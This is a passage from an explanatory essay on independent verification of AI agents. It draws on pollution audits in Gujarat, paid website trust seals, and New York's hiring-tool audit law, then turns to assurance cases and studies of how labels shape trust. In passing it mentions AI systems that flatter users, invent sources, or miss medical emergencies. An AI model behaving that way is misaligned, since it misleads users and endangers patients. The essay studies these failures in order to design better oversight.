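The new rules cut false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the result. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. The board punished the worst polluters hardest, and had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories in the year before the study. Without penalties like these, accurate reports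 might have reduced pollution much less.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed, although Duflo and colleagues give some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. It also can't show who would fund such a system permanently, because the researchers raised the money for the study. The evaluation funder 3ie reports that Gujarat's board adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, but its summary of the new rules doesn't mention central payment.

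The old system already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. None of this prevented widespread false reporting. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, which suggested that auditors were cutting corners. The clinics should also be suspicious if an auditor quotes less than the tests would cost.

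Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. J-PAL, the research network that Duflo co-founded, thinks it reasonable to assume that adapted versions would work elsewhere. For AI auditors, the conflict of interest is the same, but repeating a measurement is harder. The engineers in Gujarat could use the same instruments at the same chimney. Suppose two honest testers each hold 200 conversations with the clinics' agent, and it passes 97% of one set and 94% of the other. The standard error of the difference is

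√(0.97 × 0.03/200 + 0.94 × 0.06/200) ≈ 0.021

or about two percentage points, so a gap of three points could easily be chance. Anyone who cut the first tester's pay would be punishing bad luck. It would be fairer to have the second tester grade the first one's transcripts and repeat a few of the same conversations. For some claims, such as how much the agent refunded on May 12, a second check should give exactly the same answer.

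### Paid trust seals

A trust seal is a badge that a website displays to show that an outside organisation has approved its practices. In the 2000s the best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year. Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without seals among about half a million popular websites. Software from the company SiteAdvisor had already tested these sites. It gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that arrived, and it installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

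| Seal | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

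For TRUSTe, the first figure was 0.17% (874 of 516,183) and the second was 0.38% (50 of 13,198). A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

Edelman explains this as adverse selection. A dubious site gains a lot from looking respectable, and TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. TRUSTe also did little about sites that misbehaved after certification. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. According to its fact sheet, it had revoked two certificates in ten years.

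The comparison has some weaknesses. SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But the result held after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and visitors probably didn't know how little the seal covered. TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a site can rewrite its privacy policy and still distribute spyware.

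TRUSTe's later conduct supports the criticism. The FTC (2015), the US consumer regulator, alleged that TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled the case.

The table gives only weak evidence that a stricter seal works. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, but its good result depends on only three bad sites, and the difference was not statistically significant. When Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, the estimate was in the opposite direction, again without statistical significance. The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

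Adverse selection could affect AI certificates in the same way. A vendor whose agent has a poor reputation has more to gain from a certificate than a vendor that hospitals already trust. The clinics should ask a certifier how many applicants it refused last year and how many certificates it suspended. If both numbers are zero, the certificate is weak evidence even if the written standard is strict.

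### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires audits of automated tools that employers use to help choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and gender bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because many may not have used a tool that it covers. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its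 own decisions. The paper uses "null compliance" to mean that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

Employers also had a reason to stay silent. A single violation could cost up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but an audit that revealed discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit.

The audits that employers did publish mostly looked good. They report an impact ratio for each group:

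impact ratio = (share of the group selected) / (share of the most-selected group selected)

US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.8. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits. After accounting for candidates whose race or sex was missing from the data, they found that many of the tools' ratios could be below 0.8.

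Missing data can change an audit's result. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. Suppose the tool also rejected 30 women who didn't state their sex. The true selection rate for women is then 40/130, or 31%, and the true ratio is 0.62. An auditor could still truthfully report 0.8 by leaving those 30 candidates out.

Finding the audits took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central collection. Some employers and auditors also posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased the earlier results.

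The city did little to catch problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

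This case is closer to AI agents than the pollution and website seal cases are, and it suggests that an audit law can fail even if every auditor is honest. The employer decides whether the law applies, much as a vendor can decide whether to call its product an agent or a medical device. Most employers also rent their hiring tools, so their auditors usually can't examine the vendor's software or training data. The clinics would face the same problem with model X.

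The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites Local Law 144 as an example of a law whose scope was too narrow to change much. It warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. A certificate for the clinics' agent could fail in all three ways if the assessment behind it covered office security in detail but never tested for missed emergencies, and the vendor could still use the certificate as evidence in court.

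### A verification service for the clinics' agent

Suppose several hundred clinics use the same vendor and want a service that avoids these failures. The figures below are invented, but the steps could suit most agents that deal with customers.

The service first settles in writing which claims to test, before testing begins. The clinics and the verifier should choose the claims together, with a nurse involved, because a vendor choosing alone would probably pick claims it can already meet. Each claim needs suitable evidence, which the verifier should get from someone other than the vendor where possible.

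| Claim | Evidence | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Without approval, the agent refunds a patient at most $200 a day | A proof of the payment gate's rule, and the refunds actually paid | The gate's code, and the payment provider's own list |
| Model X writes the replies, under version 14 of the instructions | Web proofs for a random sample of replies | A notary that the verifier chooses |
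| The agent passes at least 95% of urgent symptoms to a nurse | Test conversations written by nurses, and graded samples of real ones | The verifier's test accounts, and the clinics' records |
| The vendor reruns its tests before every change | The history of changes, with dated test results | Read-only access to the vendor's systems |

The records in the last row are the weakest evidence, because the vendor writes them itself. But the verifier can compare them with signed logs whose hashes the clinics already hold, and can choose which changes to examine.

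Tests should be unannounced. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its pollution controls for the day. The verifier's test patients should therefore use the same chat window as real patients, at random times, from accounts the vendor can't identify. A few people at the clinics need to know which accounts are false so they can release the appointments and recover the refunds.

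The result should allow for chance. Suppose nurses write 400 different situations with urgent symptoms, and the agent handles 388 of them correctly, or 97%. With *p̂* as the observed pass rate and *n* as the number of conversations, an approximate 95% lower bound is

p̂ − 1.645 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = 0.97 − 1.645 × √(0.97 × 0.03/400) ≈ 0.956

The verifier can sign the claim of "at least 95%" for situations like the ones the nurses wrote, but not a claim of "at least 97%", even though the agent scored exactly 97%.

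Next, the vendor gets a structured way to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. For the clinics' agent, the vendor might have ten working days to read a draft and send evidence. If it showed that three failed conversations took place while the clinics' own calendar was down, the verifier would repeat them. The vendor couldn't ask the verifier to replace "missed 12 emergencies" with "performed well overall". The verifier should publish the corrections the vendor requested and say which it accepted.

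The verifier then signs a short result. It should list the agent and the versions tested, each claim and the evidence for it, what the verifier didn't examine, who paid, and when the result expires. It also needs a web address where the clinics' software can check that the result is still valid.

A public register should list every examination when it begins, not just the successful ones. fathomai compares what AI assurance needs to the registries that medical researchers use for clinical trials. Without a register, a vendor can keep trying until it passes. If a bad agent has a 10% chance of passing any one examination by luck, and the vendor tries five auditors independently, then

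chance of at least one pass = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The vendor could show the clinics one genuine certificate and never mention the four failures. The register should also keep old results, so that a new report doesn't replace last year's.

After issuing the result, the verifier has to watch for changes. If the agent gets a new model or tool, the verifier should run new tests before applying the result to the changed agent. If the agent gets new instructions, the verifier should run at least the tests for urgent symptoms. A change to the colour of the chat window shouldn't require any tests. The verifier can also repeat 30 test conversations every week and compare the refunds paid with the daily limit. Thirty conversations wouldn't reveal a small decline, but they would probably reveal that an agent had stopped passing on reports of chest pain.

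Suspension should be quick and easy to reverse, while revocation should require a decision and allow an appeal. If the weekly sample shows an unapproved model, the status should change to "suspended" automatically, and the clinics could have receptionists handle symptom messages that day. If the vendor falsified its test records, the verifier should revoke the result and publish the reason. The vendor should be able to appeal to someone who didn't take part in the examination.

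TRUSTe had little financial reason to revoke a certificate, because only certified sites paid it a fee. The clinics' verifier should receive its whole fee in advance and keep it whatever it finds. The verifier then wouldn't immediately lose money by revoking a certificate, though it might still lose next year's contract.

### Who should pay

Suppose this service costs $60,000 a year for an agent that 300 clinics use. Four kinds of payer could cover it.

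| Payer | Independence | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Weak if the vendor also chooses the verifier | $60,000, which the vendor adds to its prices | Vendors that want a certificate |
| Buyers' pool | Good, though the largest buyers may decide what to test | $200 per clinic if all 300 join, $600 if only 100 do | Agents with many organised buyers |
| Insurer | Good for losses it would have to pay for | Part of the premium | Vendors that buy insurance, and harms that lead to claims |
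| Public body | No stake in the sale, but depends on its budget and on politics | Taxes, or a charge on vendors | Every agent the law covers, if the staff actually look |

A buyers' pool serves the clinics best, because they are the ones who need the answer. But a clinic that pays nothing can still read a published result. If 200 of the 300 clinics decline to pay for that reason, the others pay three times as much, and some of them will leave too. The pool could publish the agent's status for everyone and give the detailed findings only to members. That would keep more members, but patients at the other clinics would know less about the agent.

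A public body doesn't have this conflict of interest, and it can examine vendors that would never volunteer, but it may still lack the skill or effort to do the work well. New York's city department found only one problem. According to the Comptroller, it neither followed its own enforcement procedure nor consulted the city's technology office.

The best arrangement is probably a fund managed by a separate body. Vendors would contribute according to their sales, and the fund would choose and pay the verifier. This arrangement is the closest to Gujarat's experiment. The money would still come from the industry, but no vendor could reward a lenient verifier with more work. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

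Such a fund would need either a law or a large group of buyers that refused to use vendors outside it. Until such a fund exists, the clinics could get some of the benefit from a contract that requires the vendor to pay for verification but lets the clinics choose the verifier.

### Choosing and checking the auditor

Purely random assignment would work badly for AI, because a firm good at testing payment software may know nothing about emergency symptoms. The fund should first list the firms with the right skills and no financial ties to the vendor, then draw one at random. If only two firms qualify, the vendor can try to please both, so random assignment will be of limited use until the field grows.

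Many evaluators have business relationships with companies whose systems they might evaluate, according to fathomai, which quotes Rumman Chowdhury as saying that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible". Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose these relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and AI companies, in either direction.

Accreditation addresses a different problem, which is that buyers can't tell which auditors are competent. Shea Brown, who runs an AI assurance firm, would build it before any other infrastructure. Brown says buyers can find an auditor's impressive career online and still not know whether the person has ever done this kind of work. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN also sees accreditors as the answer to suspicion of "pay-for-play" auditing. Gujarat's experience suggests that accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors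 but won't keep the others honest if their clients can dismiss them.

Repeating some of the work is more promising. If an overseer rechecks 20% of reports at random, and a recheck always exposes a false report, an auditor who issues *k* false reports escapes with probability

0.8ᵏ

One false report has an 80% chance of going undetected, but ten have only an 11% chance of all going undetected. Rechecking therefore deters firms that routinely falsify reports much better than it deters a firm tempted to falsify one report for a large client. For this reason, the overseer should recheck a larger share of the reports that many people depend on.

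An overseer could also test an auditor with a problem it already knows about. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for the monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI auditors, the overseer could submit one of the deliberately faulty copies that the clinics use to check automated testers, and ask for an ordinary examination. If the auditor certifies the agent, the overseer learns that the auditor failed to report a known fault, which a review of the auditor's paperwork would not have revealed.

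Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. They model it on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Somebody would have to check that body too. The public learned about the weak enforcement in New York because a second public office, which was not responsible for the first one's record, reviewed the same documents.

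### Liability and good-faith testing

Verifiers would be more careful if they had to pay for their worst mistakes. TRUSTe's certifications were meant to persuade people to rely on them, but its terms prohibited users from doing so. Edelman suggests that certifiers should face negligence claims when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care.

According to fathomai, it is almost entirely unclear who is legally liable when an AI agent passes an independent evaluation and later causes harm. Unlimited liability would drive away careful firms as well as careless ones, since no test can rule out every mistake. Brown would like specialist insurance for auditors, but insurers can't easily price the risk until the law is clearer.

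A sensible rule would make verifiers liable for the statements they sign, but not for everything the agent does. Suppose the verifier states that it tested 400 urgent situations but tested only 40, and the agent then misses a heart attack of a kind that the other 360 would have included. The verifier should share the cost. If it did all 400 tests properly and reported the 12 failures, it shouldn't have to pay when a different failure later harms a patient, because the clinics chose to use the agent after reading that result.

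The opposite problem is that a company may threaten people who find faults. A researcher who discovers that the clinics' agent reveals other patients' appointments might worry about being sued for breaking the vendor's terms of use if they report it. Chowdhury considers legal protection for independent evaluators one of the most useful things legislation could provide. Brundage and colleagues support protection for good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors follow established good practice, and warn against leaving a gap in which nobody is liable.

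Legal protection for testers should depend on how they test. A tester who uses two accounts of her own, stops as soon as one account shows the other's appointment, and tells the vendor privately should be protected. Someone who downloads 4,000 patients' records to prove the same point has caused the harm that the test was supposed to prevent. The clinics don't have to wait for a law. They can require the vendor to publish rules for testing and promise not to sue anyone who follows them.

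### The cost to small vendors

Much of the cost of verification is the same however many customers a vendor has. At $60,000 a year, it comes to $200 per clinic for a vendor with 300 clinics and $6,000 per clinic for a vendor with ten. The smaller vendor may have the better agent and still lose the contract, so large companies would have little reason to object to a rule that removed their competitors.

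A fund based on sales would solve part of the problem, because the small vendor would no longer pay as much as the large one. Vendors can also share evidence. If 50 of them use the same payment gate with different limits, one firm can verify the gate once, and each vendor then only has to show that it installed the gate correctly and set the right limit. The company behind model X should likewise pay for the evidence about the model, since it can spread the cost over far more customers.

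Some checks are already cheap, including statistical tests of the model and machine-checked proofs of the payment gate, so nurses' time will probably be the largest expense. Vendors of similar agents could share a private collection of test patients, though each vendor that joins increases the risk that the collection will leak.

Desai, who raised the same worry about the White House accord, argues that the requirements should match the risks. A vendor can lower its bill by limiting what its agent can do. An agent that books appointments but can't pay refunds or discuss symptoms needs perhaps a tenth of the tests. The small vendor could start with that agent and add refunds once it has enough customers to pay for the extra tests.

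Having no verification doesn't help small vendors either. Edelman notes that people who can't tell which websites are safe may stick with well-known ones. Similarly, a clinic with no evidence about either agent will probably buy from the company it has heard of. A cheap, credible verification result would give the unknown vendor a way to compete.

These replies only partly answer the objection. For some agents, even the cheapest adequate check will cost more than a small company can pay. If the agent only books appointments, the clinics could reasonably accept weaker evidence and let the vendor grow. But a vendor shouldn't sell an agent that decides which patients need a nurse if it can't afford to find out how often the agent misses a heart attack.

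## How a buyer or user decides whether to trust an agent

After an independent firm examines the vendor's agent and signs a result, the clinics still have to decide whether to let the agent talk to patients. Their decision depends on how good the evidence is and on how much they would gain from a good agent and lose from a bad one.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trusting an agent means being willing to rely on it despite the risk that it will fail. An agent is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed, though misplaced trust can be very valuable to a swindler. On this view, an audit is worth having if it helps people tell who deserves trust, but not if it only makes them more trusting.

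O'Neill thinks opinion polls don't help people decide whether to trust a particular person. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. Those figures describe attitudes to two professions, but someone judging a particular doctor's claim or promise needs evidence about that doctor's honesty, competence, reliability and motivation.

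Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, turn the distinction into a test. In their account, people trust an AI system to keep a particular "contract", such as booking the right patient, and accept the risk that it won't. The system is trustworthy for that contract if it is capable of keeping it. The clinics could therefore trust the agent with bookings but not with symptoms. Their trust is warranted only if the agent's trustworthiness causes it. To find out, an experimenter can measure people's trust, make the system worse, and measure again:

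warranted trust = trust in the working system − trust in the damaged system

If a manager trusts an agent because its chat window looks professional, she would trust it just as much if its model were damaged, so her trust is unwarranted even if the agent is excellent. Trusting a certificate is also unwarranted if bad agents can get it as easily as good ones, which was the problem with TRUSTe's seal.

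### The clinics' decision

All the figures in this example are invented. The clinics think there is a 20% chance that the agent is unfit, perhaps because it misses emergencies or pays fraudsters. A fit agent would gain them $100,000 a year, and an unfit one would lose them $600,000. Without any check, the average result of using it is

0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $600,000 = −$40,000

so they should decline, even though the agent is probably fine. They would break even if the chance of unfitness were one in seven, or about 14%.

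Now suppose they can buy a check that passes 95% of fit agents and 30% of unfit ones. If the agent passes,

chance it is unfit = (0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.06/0.82 ≈ 7%

That is below 14%, so they should use it. If they use the agent only when it passes, the average result is

0.76 × $100,000 − 0.06 × $600,000 = $40,000

Without the check they would decline and get nothing, so $40,000 is the most they should pay for it.

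A compliant auditor, who wants the vendor's business next year, might pass 90% of unfit agents. After a pass from that auditor, the chance that the agent is unfit is 0.18/0.94, or about 19%, barely below the clinics' starting estimate of 20%. The clinics should still decline the agent, so the check is worth nothing to them. If they trusted the certificate and used the agent, they would lose $32,000 a year on average.

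Buyers often don't know which kind of auditor they have. If each kind is equally likely, an unfit agent has a 60% chance of passing, and the check is worth only $4,000. Finding out which kind they have first would raise the check's average value to $20,000, because the clinics could use the strict auditor's result and ignore the other's. So they could reasonably spend up to $16,000 to learn how the auditor behaves, for example by submitting copies of the agent with planted faults.

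The calculation also assumes that the check covered the agent the clinics are buying. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* warns that this is unlikely if the report doesn't list tools and versions.

A more serious objection is that the $600,000 figure combines lost money with harm to patients. Many doctors would not accept one missed heart attack for any saving on booking. They can set a separate minimum standard for emergencies and calculate the combined figure only for agents that meet it.

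### An assurance case

The clinics' 20% was a guess. An assurance case lets them examine the basis for such a guess. It is a structured argument that a system is good enough for a stated use. It contains a top claim, the sub-claims that support it, evidence for each sub-claim, and the remaining doubts. Engineers call a doubt that could undo a claim a "defeater".

The top claim has to be specific. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends that the claim name the versions, tasks, tools, operating conditions, lines of authority and acceptable risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a trial case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case's top claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing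 unacceptable harm in the next three months.

Tests alone could hardly support that claim. By the 3/n rule for clean results, RobotCorp would need about 30,000 independent three-month periods without unacceptable harm, so the argument has to depend largely on controls around the agent. The case concludes only that someone could make the argument once the controls and the evidence exist, not that the agent is ready to use.

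For the clinics, the top claim might be that from January to March, model X with version 14 of the instructions will handle bookings, refunds and symptom messages without a preventable serious injury or more than $5,000 in wrong refunds. The evidence below is invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Without approval, the agent refunds a patient at most $200 a day | A machine-checked proof of the payment gate, and the payment provider's list | One person may control several patient accounts |
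| The agent passes at least 95% of urgent symptoms to a nurse | 388 correct results in 400 conversations written by nurses | The nurses wrote fluent English, and some patients don't |
| Patients get the agent that the verifier tested | Weekly web proofs, and the vendor's history of changes | The model company could change what runs behind its server |
| Staff can take over within 15 minutes if the agent fails | A drill in which receptionists took over in nine minutes | The drill took place on a Tuesday morning, not a Saturday night |

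Even if all four sub-claims are true, the top claim doesn't follow. The agent could pass a message about chest pain to a nurse who doesn't open it for three hours. The second sub-claim also allows the agent to miss one urgent message in 20. The clinics need a fifth sub-claim, that a nurse reads every urgent message within ten minutes, including those the agent misses. To make it true, they might need a keyword rule outside the model that forwards any message that mentions chest pain, and a nurse on duty to read those messages.

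Sub-claims can also share a weakness. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), researchers had language models review assurance cases. One model, DeepSeek-R1, objected that a case for Baidu's Apollo self-driving software used the same test logs to support two claims, and that the logs might not be thorough enough for both. The clinics have a similar problem with the vendor's change history. If the vendor falsified it, the third sub-claim loses much of its support, and the test results behind the second may belong to a different version.

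*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) points out that varied evidence isn't necessarily independent, and proposes a ledger that never carries evidence over from one deployment to another. That rule is too strict for a buyer, who should give some weight to a year of good service at a similar group of clinics, but not much if those clinics use a different calendar or never let the agent discuss symptoms.

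Doubts about separate sub-claims add up faster than people tend to expect. Suppose the clinics are 95% sure of each of the five, and the top claim needs them all. Without knowing how the doubts are related, they can say only that

chance that all five hold ≥ 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75%

The chance that the agent is unfit could then be as high as 25%, well above their break-even point of 14%. They would have to be a little over 97% sure of every sub-claim, or reduce the losses from mistakes.

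### Limits, trials and actions that staff can undo

Making mistakes less costly is often easier. Suppose the clinics lower the refund limit and send every message that mentions a symptom straight to a nurse. The agent now does less, so a fit one gains them only $70,000, but an unfit one loses them $150,000 instead of $600,000. Without any check, the average result is

0.8 × $70,000 − 0.2 × $150,000 = $26,000

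and they can accept up to a 32% chance that the agent is unfit. The assurance case that was too weak for the full agent is strong enough for this one.

The clinics could widen the permissions later. That would gain them another $30,000 if the agent is fit and cost them another $450,000 if it isn't, so it is worth it only if the chance that the agent is unfit is below one in 16, or about 6%. The strict auditor's pass left that chance at 7%, which is slightly too high.

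A trial period can supply the rest. Suppose a fit agent has a 95% chance of getting through three months without a serious fault, and an unfit one has a 40% chance. If the agent passes both the strict check and the trial,

chance it is unfit = (0.06 × 0.40) / (0.06 × 0.40 + 0.76 × 0.95) ≈ 3%

and the clinics can widen its permissions. This assumes that the trial is as good at exposing agents the auditor wrongly passed as any other unfit agents. If those agents have rare faults, which the trial would reveal only 10% of the time, the chance stays at about 7%, and the clinics should keep the limits.

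A trial is much more informative about some tasks than others. Reid and colleagues explain that agents do well at programming partly because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. A wrong booking also surfaces quickly, when two patients arrive for the same appointment. Harm from bad medical advice may appear only after the trial, if the clinics hear of it at all, so three months without reported problems are poor evidence about the agent's medical advice, even though they are good evidence about its bookings.

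It also helps if staff can undo what the agent does. The clinics could hold refunds until six o'clock, so that a receptionist can cancel any strange ones before the money is sent. They could also have the agent reserve a new appointment before it cancels the old one. These delays would inconvenience patients little. But staff can't take back a message telling a patient not to worry, so the clinics need the strongest evidence about the agent, or the tightest limits on it, where it gives advice.

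### What labels do to people's trust

Patients won't read an assurance case, but they might notice a badge on the chat window. Experiments have had mixed results on whether badges raise trust, and few test whether badges raise it only when trust is warranted.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with fictional AI systems. In the largest, with 846 people, mostly in Britain, a certification label raised ratings of a system's competence by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was about as large for a system that recommends music as for one that screens job applicants. In another experiment, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one, though neither label gave a test result. People who had seen a certified system also had less confidence in the competence of an uncertified one.

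Participants in these experiments didn't use the systems, and the systems' quality never varied. The label alone raised trust, and it would presumably have done so just as much for a terrible system. The results therefore can't show that the trust was warranted.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found that certificates and mathematical proofs had almost no effect on people's trust in an AI financial adviser. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing an inheritance of €100,000 through an adviser. One group got an AI adviser with no assurance, the second got one with a certificate, the third got one with a mathematical proof that it followed clients' preferences, and the fourth got a certified human. Trust in the three AI advisers was 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5, in that order. The average investments were about €51,700, €54,500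 and €56,000, and the differences were not statistically significant. People who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better, although most people would find such proofs as hard to follow as the AI itself.

The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the participants that their investments had gained 10% a year, and told the rest that theirs had lost 3% a year. This news affected trust much more than the certificate or the proof had. Judging an adviser by its results is reasonable over many investments, but each participant saw only one result, which was assigned at random.

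The two sets of results may differ partly because of the wording. Tausch and colleagues told participants what each kind of assurance did not guarantee, while de Almeida and colleagues told them that experts had verified the system against a set of criteria. Earlier studies also had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one proposed explanation, that labels work best for systems people already find moderately trustworthy.

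People can also say a factor is important to them without being influenced by it. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important, but in their own experiment the certificate made no significant difference.

People respond to more specific information. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) showed 3,000 American adults pairs of imaginary medical visits in which AI diagnosed a rash, and asked which visit they would choose.

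| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, compared with worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| A clinician is present | 18.4 |
| AI trained on data that represents the US population, compared with no information | 11.9 |
| Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration | 11.1 |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital | 11.1 |
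| Certified by the local hospital | 7.8 |

This ranking is sensible, since performance matters more to a patient than a stamp of approval. But the respondents were told the AI's true performance on a card, and real patients can seldom find it out. The respondents also treated AI trained mostly on data from white, wealthy men no differently from AI with undisclosed training data. Perhaps they assumed the worst about undisclosed data or didn't see why the training data mattered for a rash.

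Zhu, Stroud and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), asking 340 American patients about labels for a smartwatch app that detects irregular heartbeats. Regulatory approval, high accuracy, a clinician's oversight and an explanation of the benefits each made people 14% to 19% more likely to trust the app. How the company would look for and manage faults mattered less to them, though this may be the most important information about an agent whose maker changes its instructions every two weeks.

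### Whether trust follows quality

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) came closer to testing whether trust is warranted, because they varied the quality of the evidence. They showed AI-written search answers to 4,927 American adults. Adding links to sources raised trust as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. A system that invents its sources would therefore have gained as much trust as one that checks them.

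*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers gave 330 people 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could rely on their own judgment or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw each system's accuracy score, but a third of the bad systems had high scores too.

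Without scores, people chose bad systems about as often as if they had picked at random, and they learned little about how common bad systems were. With scores, they avoided many of the bad systems and earned significantly more when six or fewer of the ten were bad. When nine were bad, the improvement in earnings was not significant, partly because a high score was less reliable when most systems were bad. With three bad systems out of ten, only one of the eight with high scores was bad, but with nine bad systems, three out of four with high scores were. The clinics face the same problem. If half the agents on the market were unfit instead of a fifth, an agent that passed the strict auditor would still have a 24% chance of being unfit, and the clinics should decline it.

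The scores helped people choose better systems but did not change how often they relied on AI. Another group of 30 participants could see exactly which systems were good, yet they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions. In earlier studies of these tasks, people working alone were right 50% to 60% of the time, so most would have done better by handing over every decision. Trusting a good system too little is also a mistake, and better labels alone may not correct it.

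Warnings have a different weakness, because users can trust a system less and still follow its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels disclosing that an AI system tells people what they want to hear. Among 2,610 participants, the labels slightly reduced trust in the system but had little effect on how far its advice influenced them.

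A clinic that puts a certification badge on its chat window may raise patients' trust in everything the agent does, including things the certificate doesn't cover. A warning would probably do little to correct that. A button that calls a nurse would be more useful than the badge or the warning, because it works even if the patient has misjudged the agent.

### What one person can check

Ruth can't run a statistical test or read a proof, but in a few minutes she can do the following before she relies on an agent:

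- Find out which company runs it and how to reach a person there. The agent's own account of which model it uses isn't reliable.
- Look up any seal on the certifier's own website and see which product and dates it covers. In Amtivo's *Britain's Trust Problem*, a British survey by a certification company, one person in three fell for trust marks that the company had invented.
- Open one or two of the links in an answer, and see whether the pages exist and support it.
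- Ask an important question again in different words, since many agents give different results when someone rephrases a request.
- Read what the agent may do with her accounts, remove anything it doesn't need and set a spending limit.
- Confirm what it did somewhere else, for example by checking the clinic's calendar for the appointment or her bank for the refund.

The last two are the most useful, because they limit or reveal a mistake without her having to judge the agent. She learns much less from trying the agent out. If it answers ten questions correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%, and she can only check answers she already knows.

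Users have good reason to rely on an institution for some decisions, because they can't always judge an agent's work themselves. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) applies to AI an economist's term for services whose quality customers can't fully judge even after using them, such as some car repairs. Ruth will find out whether the agent moved her appointment, but she may never learn whether its advice about a mole was sound, or may learn too late. For advice of that kind, a regulator or hospital that has tested the agent on thousands of cases knows far more than she could learn by using it.

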